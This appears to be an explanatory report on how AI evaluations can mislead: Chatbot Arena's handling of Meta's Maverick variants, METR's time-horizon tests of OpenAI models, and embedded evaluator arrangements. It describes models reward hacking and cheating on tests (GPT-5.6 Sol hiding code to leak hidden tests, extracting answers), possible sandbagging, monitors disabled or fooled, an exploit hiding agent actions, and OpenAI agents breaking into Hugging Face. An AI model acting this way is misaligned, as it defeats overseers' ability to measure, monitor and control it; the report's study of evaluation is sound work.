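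Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a "chat optimized version" that also did well on Chatbot Arena. *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes both her statement and Arena's, which came two days after the release. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human preferences. Arena also released more than 2,000 battles for public review, promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and announced stricter policies (Willison, 2025).

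The Decoder (2025) reported that the released Maverick was in 32nd place by 12 April, but cautioned that the differences between models' scores were often marginal. This version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Style probably explains much of the gap. In an example from Surge AI, someone asked the experimental version what time it was, and it avoided the question with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis. Testing both versions on questions with known answers would show whether Meta's tuning changed anything else.

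The 32nd place may also understate the released model's capability. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page lists it as 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time on an index that combines many benchmarks. The two lists contain different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable, but the index suggests that the released Maverick was fairly strong.

### Private testing and access to data

At the end of April, Singh and colleagues argued that Meta's case was part of a wider problem. Most of them work at Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this. They combined data from several sources, covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

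Developers can test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under code names. To identify the developers, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

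These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its developer. The Logic reports that Cohere corrected its figures for Google after publication. The counts cover only three months, so they may also understate private testing by developers with no upcoming launch.

Developers also get data from their private variants. A company that serves its model through its own interface sees every prompt visitors send, while developers who rely on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data on their models. Singh and colleagues estimated each group's share of the data from the number of battles its models took part in.

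| Developer or group | Estimated share of the data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models, including these two | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

The site also showed some models much more often than others. A single OpenAI or Google model could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the small developer Reka appeared in more than 3.3%.

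This data could help a developer prepare for future battles because some prompts recur. About 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from the arena. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

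| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while accuracy on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. If visitors voted as GPT-4o did, the model's rating would rise by about 200 points. The training apparently taught the model to give answers that suit these prompts and this judge, without adding to its general knowledge.

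Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating is based on older prompts, and the prompts were changing. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear than proprietary ones (88% to 89%, compared with 80%).

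### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of these findings in a point-by-point reply. The table shows both positions on each dispute and how far later evidence or simple arithmetic settles it.

| Dispute | Singh and colleagues | Arena | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of open models | 8.9% for fully open-source models | 40.9% for all open models | Settled, since the groups differ |
| Testing policy | Unstated | Public since March 2024 | Partly settled |
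| Access to private testing | A few preferred developers | Any developer, if capacity allows | Open |
| Training on arena data | Gain of 112% | ArenaHard is not the arena | Open |
| Identical models | Ratings of 1069 and 1052 | Within the margin of error | Settled, as chance |
| Gain from testing many variants | About 100 points from 10 variants | About 11 points from 50 variants | Each side measured something different |

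The dispute about open models is mostly about what counts as open. In Singh and colleagues' figures, open-weight and fully open-source models together make up 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%.

Each side is partly right about the testing policy. Arena had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024, but in its reply it promised to "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later included that statement. A developer who had read the earlier rules might not have known that it could submit 27 variants.

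Arena also pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The nine include image models and some models that Singh and colleagues submitted for their study. The count shows that Cohere had access to such testing by then, but not that every developer knew about it. Arena said the number of battles is unequal because it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors.

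Arena's objection to the training experiment is correct, because no human voted in it. Singh and colleagues anticipate this objection by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the site's rankings. But that correlation comes from ordinary models and may be weaker for a model trained on arena prompts. Checking this would require entering the three fine-tuned models in real battles.

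Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same model. Arena rated them 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of 27 and about 20 points. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 17 points, so chance would typically produce a gap the size of this 15-point one. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a developer who published only the higher rating would have gained those places by luck.

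Arena's first public response stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, but did not address this kind of selection. Willison objected that a company could still test dozens of variants and release the one that scored highest, leaving the other scores unpublished.

### How much luck adds to the best of many

Suppose a developer tests N variants that are all equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The highest rating will, on average, be:

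true rating + m × σ

Here m is the average maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table uses a σ of 10 points, which is roughly the error after 1,200 votes between evenly matched models.

| Variants tested | m | Average gain from luck (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 19.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

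The gain from testing more variants rises quickly at first and then slowly, but the limit of three that Singh and colleagues recommend would still remove much of it. A 20-point lead means winning only 53% of battles, but it can move a model past several others with similar scores.

More votes reduce the error. After 3,000 votes, σ is about 6 points, and the best-scoring of 50 equally capable variants would gain about 14 points. Arena estimated a similar gain of 11 points from a simulation based on its own data.

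Singh and colleagues calculated the 100 points differently, by drawing the ratings of simulated variants from a normal distribution and recording the highest. To gain 100 points from 10 draws, the ratings need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the random error after a few thousand votes. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with random error, and that its result depends entirely on the standard deviation the researchers chose. But Arena's own simulation left out the real differences, because it assumed the variants were identical.

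The two parts can be separated. Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings. On average, the chosen variant's measured rating exceeds the average variant's true rating by m × √(τ² + σ²). Of that excess, a share of τ²/(τ² + σ²) is real and the rest is luck. For 10 variants and a σ of 10 points:

| | Equal variants (τ = 0) | Different variants (τ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Excess in the measured rating | 15.4 | 34.4 |
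| Real advantage of the chosen variant | 0 | 27.5 |
| Luck | 15.4 | 6.9 |
| Expected excess in a fresh test | 0 | 27.5 |

When the variants really differ, the total gain is larger but luck accounts for less of it. If the spread of 65 points were realistic, luck would explain only 2 or 3 of the 100 points, and the rest would come from choosing a better variant.

Testing the chosen variant again removes the selection bias because the errors in the new votes have nothing to do with the choice, so the variant's expected rating is its true one. This also works for a prompt chosen after seeing the scores. If the new rating includes the old votes, though, the bias shrinks only gradually. With 1,200 votes from the private test and 3,600 new ones, a quarter of the 15.4-point bias, or 3.9 points, remains.

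Arena considers the real part of the gain legitimate because benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model. This reasoning is fair if the aim is to please visitors, but less convincing if the rating is supposed to measure capability, since a variant can win more votes without being better at anything else.

Luck can't explain much of Maverick's fall from 2nd to 32nd. In another test by Singh and colleagues, two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If models near the top were about as closely spaced, 30 places would be more than 100 points, while the best of 27 equally good variants would gain only about 20 points from luck. The experimental version was probably much better at winning votes than the released one, so fresh votes on it would have confirmed its high rating, and the problem could be found only by testing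 the version that Meta released.

### The rules in late 2026

Arena has since adopted parts of both remedies. Its policy as of late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a developer privately test as many variants as the site has capacity for. Arena gives the developer the results in private after at least 1,000 votes, and the developer can withdraw a variant before then. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it doesn't stop testing it, and it publishes the score.

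If a developer releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Arena introduced this label in September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena had planned to require 2,000 fresh votes, and only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label now applies regardless of how many variants the developer tested, but the policy no longer gives a number of votes, and it doesn't specify whether the private votes stay in the final score. Arena can exclude old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards.

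Arena's strictest rule on model versions covers models that get a public score before their general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make that model generally available within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This rule would have applied to Maverick only if Meta had used the pre-release scoring process, but a separate rule now restricts the whole leaderboard to publicly available models.

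Arena has also closed a smaller gap between the tested model and the product. The April version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allowed developers to choose a system prompt for their public models. The October version no longer includes that permission. Since July 2025, Arena has also discarded most copies of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and it now keeps a public list of retired models.

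Arena hasn't adopted the two recommendations that would directly limit selection, which were to cap private variants and to publish every score. Willison had asked for less, a footnote on each leading model with the number of variants its developer tested and their scores. The policy doesn't require this footnote, so readers of a preliminary score can't tell whether it is the only result or the best of 25.

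## METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models

METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, tests some of OpenAI's models before release. It measures a model's time horizon itself, but its conclusions also depend on what OpenAI tells it about the model. Its evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) show how much the test method can change the result and how much METR has to accept from OpenAI without checking.

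### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each software task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing contractors who complete it. To evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used 170 tasks from three collections. SWAA has very short software tasks, HCAST covers areas such as cybersecurity and general software engineering, and RE-Bench has AI research problems that require experiments.

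The model attempts every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% success on very short tasks and falls towards zero on very long ones. It can be written as:

odds of success = (time horizon / human time)^k

The exponent k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the odds are even and the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a k of about 0.82. The curve then gives these success rates:

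| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 69% |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 29% |
| 20 hours | 16% |

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Because the curve is fairly flat, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. Near the middle of the curve, raising the success rate by 7 percentage points lengthens the horizon by about 40%.

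METR's 95% interval for this model was wide, from 75 to 350 minutes. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test. All the models face the same tasks, so the errors in their estimates tend to go in the same direction, and METR can compare two models more precisely than it can measure either one.

### Method checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR repeated its calculation under different choices to find out whether it was badly underestimating the model.

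| Choice | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2h 42m |
| Count exploited bugs as successes | 3h 50m |
| Remove seven faulty tasks | 3h 28m |
| Make both changes | 5h 15m |
| Use OpenAI's Codex harness | Under 1h |

The first change concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut, such as a bug in the scoring program, instead of doing the task. A monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's staff confirmed that 14 involved cheating and marked those as failures. Counting those 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as successes lengthens the horizon by about 40%. The cheating was therefore probably concentrated in the longer tasks, where it most affects the 50% point.

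METR found the seven faulty tasks by reading failed runs. It calls this procedure highly biased because it leaves out successful runs. Some of the tasks were ambiguous, and others assumed tools that the model didn't have. Removing the tasks also lengthened GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, so the faults made both models' horizons too short but hardly affected the comparison between them.

Codex gave the lowest result, although METR couldn't run it on exactly the same tasks. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different kind of work. A simple harness with compaction also did worse than METR's own. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators of the company's models to run at least a baseline through Codex. That is sensible if they also try other harnesses and report the best result, but an evaluator who had used only Codex here would have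 reported less than 40% of METR's estimate.

METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget to that point, partly because its harness used more tokens per action with OpenAI's Responses API. The model's performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens. AISI found much larger gains from bigger budgets in its cyber tests. METR's result therefore supports a limit of this size for this model and these tasks, but not for agents in general.

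### Why METR thought it had not missed much

The estimate was only slightly above GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes and fitted the trend of earlier models. Benchmark scores from OpenAI also suggested a mild improvement. METR then gave the model two projects that it estimated would take a programmer more than 20 hours, a stargazing guide and a text adventure game. All ten attempts failed, including six by an earlier checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training).

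Those failures are better evidence against a very long horizon than for the exact estimate. Ten failures in a row would happen about 17% of the time if the true horizon were 2 hours 42 minutes, about 6% of the time if it were 5 hours 15 minutes, and about 0.1% of the time if it were 20 hours. These figures overstate the strength of the evidence because all ten attempts were at the same two projects.

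METR also looked for sandbagging in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. Its monitor flagged seven runs, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could have missed some real ones. METR acknowledges that this evidence is weak.

METR was confident mainly because the result was far below anything it considered dangerous. It wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep themselves running without human control. It extended the trend from past models, allowed for OpenAI having had a similar model 60 days earlier, and took a pessimistic value from the range of forecasts. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR considered even 20 hours too short for either danger. It added that agents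 usually do worse in real work than on benchmarks, citing evidence that included its own trial of developer productivity.

This margin is smaller if both changes in the table are right. METR's pessimistic forecast was 2.3 times the upper end of the interval for the main result. With both changes, the upper end rises from 5 hours 50 minutes to 17.4 hours, and multiplying by 2.3 gives a forecast of about 40 hours, which METR's argument that 20 hours is safe wouldn't cover. However, METR has good reasons to reject one of the changes, because it considers the 14 cheating runs unambiguous.

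METR's later estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 6 hours, well within the forecast. But according to OpenAI's playbook, the first estimate was about 13 hours, before METR's reviewers removed successes that came from reward hacking.

### What METR took on trust

METR sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model and published a summary of the answers. METR stated that it had not verified the answers and had assumed they were true. If an answer were false, the conclusion based on it would be unsupported.

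| OpenAI's assurance | Conclusion that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Relevant abilities were not artificially suppressed | The measured horizon is close to what the model can do |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Transcripts without signs of sandbagging are evidence of honest effort |
| There is no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume | People and monitors who read such reasoning can catch deception |
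| The measured abilities fit the growth in training compute | The model is an ordinary step beyond GPT-5, without a sudden gain in its ability to deceive |
| OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts METR's core results | METR's tests agree with what OpenAI has seen internally |
| OpenAI has shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | A better harness would not change the assessment |
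| OpenAI doesn't rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or give it security-critical work without some human oversight | The model had no easy way to tamper with the evidence |
| OpenAI's confidential information about the forecast is correct | A horizon above 20 hours within six months is unlikely |

The first assurance matters most, because METR's other checks might not reveal that it was false. If OpenAI had trained a model with a 10-hour horizon to perform like one with a 3-hour horizon, the measured value would still fit the trend. The model might underperform out of trained habit, as password-locked models do, without mentioning it in its reasoning. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this.

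Several of the assurances are also narrower than they appear. An elicitation technique that lengthened the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 4 hours might not count as a drastic improvement, so OpenAI could keep it private without contradicting its assurance. Indirect training pressure could teach a model to hide its reasoning, and OpenAI ruled out only direct pressure.

METR also needed OpenAI to tell it which model it was testing. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report on 14 November. The report's results come from after the warning, except where it clearly refers to an early checkpoint.

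### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

For its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) again had access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for Codex, updated answers to METR's questions, and a "railfree" version of the model, which apparently lacked some of the safeguards.

This time, the measurement depended mostly on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness.

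To see why the scoring rule matters, suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five cheating runs. The table gives its success rate under each rule next to Sol's actual horizon.

| Treatment of cheating | Success on the invented task | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 20% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 40% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
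| Success | 70% | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each rule for scoring cheating involves a guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard rule, underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs overestimates a model that cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution.

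Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for Sol on several long tasks that would have been the most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The estimate of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, because the curve is extrapolated well past the tasks to which it was fitted. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

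The scoring rule had mattered much less for earlier models.

| Model | Cheating as failure | Cheating as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 3.8 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | About 6 hours | About 13 hours | About 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | Over 270 hours | Over 24 |

Part of this growth may come from more cheating and part from a shortage of tasks long enough for newer models. METR also switched to a revised task set, Time Horizon 1.1, between the first and last tests. METR notes that the harness's prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different rate from the same model.

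Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* observes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both, so the ranking also depends on the scoring rule.

Without a reliable horizon, METR relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and that it couldn't fully automate AI research. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is weaker than a successful test would have been. The trend can't reveal a sudden jump, because extrapolating it assumes there isn't one. The scores could reveal a jump, but they came from OpenAI, which had an interest in staying below its own risk threshold for self-improving AI.

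Sol cheated openly, and OpenAI detected the incidents and shared them with METR. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous behaviour too. But Transformer points out that Apollo Research, another evaluator, found Sol far less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested. Sol may have noticed the tests less often, or it may have noticed them and left that out of its reasoning. METR also warns that a later model with fewer visible faults might only be better at avoiding detection.

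### Review rights and silent exits

METR did both evaluations under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. According to METR, both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions and made no other change it considered problematic. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information or access, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight.

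METR's statement is good evidence that OpenAI's review didn't distort these two reports. It is weaker evidence about the arrangement as a whole, because readers might not hear about a report that OpenAI had blocked. An evaluator who knows that the company must approve a report may also soften it before submitting it.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it hard to shut down.

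None of the companies had the right to approve this report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments. They still had other ways to influence what readers learned:

- A company could leave the project without any public notice at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- It could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
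- METR wanted to keep good relationships with the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between them.

Because companies could leave the project silently, the results may suffer from the same selection problem that private variants create on Chatbot Arena. Readers know that four companies stayed but can't tell whether a fifth left after seeing METR's findings. The redactions probably matter less, since METR says it mentioned every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR disclosed these terms, so readers can at least judge the possible bias.

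### What more access would fix

METR's access had already improved since 2023, when its team tested early versions of GPT-4. METR later insisted that those tests weren't an audit, because its staff couldn't fine-tune the model and never had the final version. For both later evaluations, METR had the final version of the model being tested and could see its reasoning.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. It divides model access into levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the replies, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internal state, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access lets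 the evaluator read and change everything inside the model.

Charnock and colleagues define three overall access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were closest to AL1, but METR had only about two weeks. The minimum for AL1 is 20 business days, following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

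The table applies their scheme to METR's evaluations.

| Additional access | What METR could do with it | Cost or risk to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Try to recover suppressed abilities | Evaluators could create a more dangerous version or learn how to bypass safeguards |
| Probabilities of the next word | Estimate success with less random error | They could reveal details of the model's architecture |
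| Full view of the model's internal activity | Look for signs of sandbagging that don't appear in the reasoning | Evaluators might be able to reconstruct parts of the model |
| Full internal test reports | Check for results that contradict its own | The reports may contain trade secrets or hazardous information |
| Details of the training data and process | Search for test items and check for pressure to hide reasoning | Competitors could copy the methods if they leaked |
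| More time | Repeat tests and compare harnesses on identical tasks | Staff have to supervise, and a release may be late |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, having evaluators work on site, or issuing temporary accounts that record what each person does. They consider AL2 clearly within reach. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so their claims about AL3 rest on experiments with open models, such as those on sandbagging. Giving evaluators more time can also create a problem, because a model may change during a 20-day evaluation and no longer match the one the company releases.

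The cheating problem with Sol comes mainly from METR's task set, which had exploitable bugs and too few long tasks. Access to fine-tuning or to the model's internals would not have fixed these flaws. More time could have helped, because METR could have repaired the bugs and rerun the affected tasks.

An evaluator with only brief access to a model may also be unable to check a fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't verify the final version, so the only evidence that the fix worked was OpenAI's word.

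### The promise of embedded evaluators

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face, which made outside checks a public issue. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised much deeper access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman promised "employee-like access".

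According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers had already spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. A tester with only a customer's interface couldn't have done this.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, ran a similar test at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

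This pilot gave METR and Redwood deeper access but set stricter limits on what they could publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

Researchers from METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They did not have enough time or people to read all the material, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

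### OpenAI's dispute with dismissed staff

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both sides' accounts.

Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but received no details and nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once had access to it for her work and IT had failed to remove that access. All three disputed OpenAI's explanations and warned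 that the dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking.

OpenAI said all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The three had urged OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators, ensure its models' reasoning could still be monitored, and protect open discussion with outside researchers. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

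The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't published details of the violations. It may have legal reasons not to, as thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* concedes while largely siding with the researchers. The dismissals could affect evaluations whoever is right, because evaluators often learn where to look from employees, who are likely to say less if they don't know what they may discuss. The researchers' letter therefore asked OpenAI to set out clear rules for working with outside safety organisations.

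### The terms in November

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Duration | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | OpenAI approves which employees it may speak to |
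| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not given | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by analysing the model's internals | Not given | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

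This is more access than METR had for its capability tests, but much less than an employee has. Depending on the project, the assessors can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR (in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. In October, METR had proposed access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has.

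OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. These are fair points about a first attempt, but in September Altman promised employee-like access.

The rules on publication are better than in the summer pilot, at least for Apollo. OpenAI may redact confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only after establishing it independently or getting OpenAI's formal confirmation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of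 the agreement.

Money is another source of influence. CNBC (2026) reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation and had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic chose Faculty, owned by the consulting company Accenture, as an embedded evaluator and is paying it directly. Anthropic said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was discussing pilots in which METR and other nonprofits would use their own money. Independent funding removes only part of the pressure to please the company, because the evaluator still needs the company's permission to enter.

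Apollo's project could test two of the assurances METR had to accept in 2025. It will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, and whether reasoning about such subversion would be detectable. The work starts in November and will take four months, so full results can't be ready before 2027. None of the four projects has the stated task of checking whether OpenAI suppressed a model's abilities or shared its best elicitation techniques, so a time horizon measured in the meantime would still depend on OpenAI's assurances about both.

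## Replicating results and combining methods

METR had to rely on OpenAI's answers because it could test the company's models only on the company's terms. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and check the developer's scores without asking.

An evaluator can rerun the developer's test with the same tasks and settings, which catches problems such as a bug or an unusually lucky run. Measuring the same ability with a different set-up can also expose effects of the test method that a rerun would repeat. Glazunov and Brand did both with CyberSecEval 2, and only their new harness revealed how much the original prompt had understated GPT-4 Turbo's ability.

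When a rerun disagrees with the original result, someone has made an error or left out a setting. Scores from two different methods may both be correct even if they disagree.

### A test without DeepSeek's help

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes their weights. An earlier evaluation found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost and security. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended temperature, system prompt and other settings.

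CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to rule out errors in how it ran the model, since faulty hosting can distort an open-weight model's scores.

DeepSeek and CAISI still reached different conclusions. DeepSeek's figures showed V4 to be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, while CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of which it describes as held out. One is PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. The other is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract reasoning puzzles.

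| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security) | 32% | 46% | 32% |
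| PortBench (coding, held out) | 41% | 60% | 44% |
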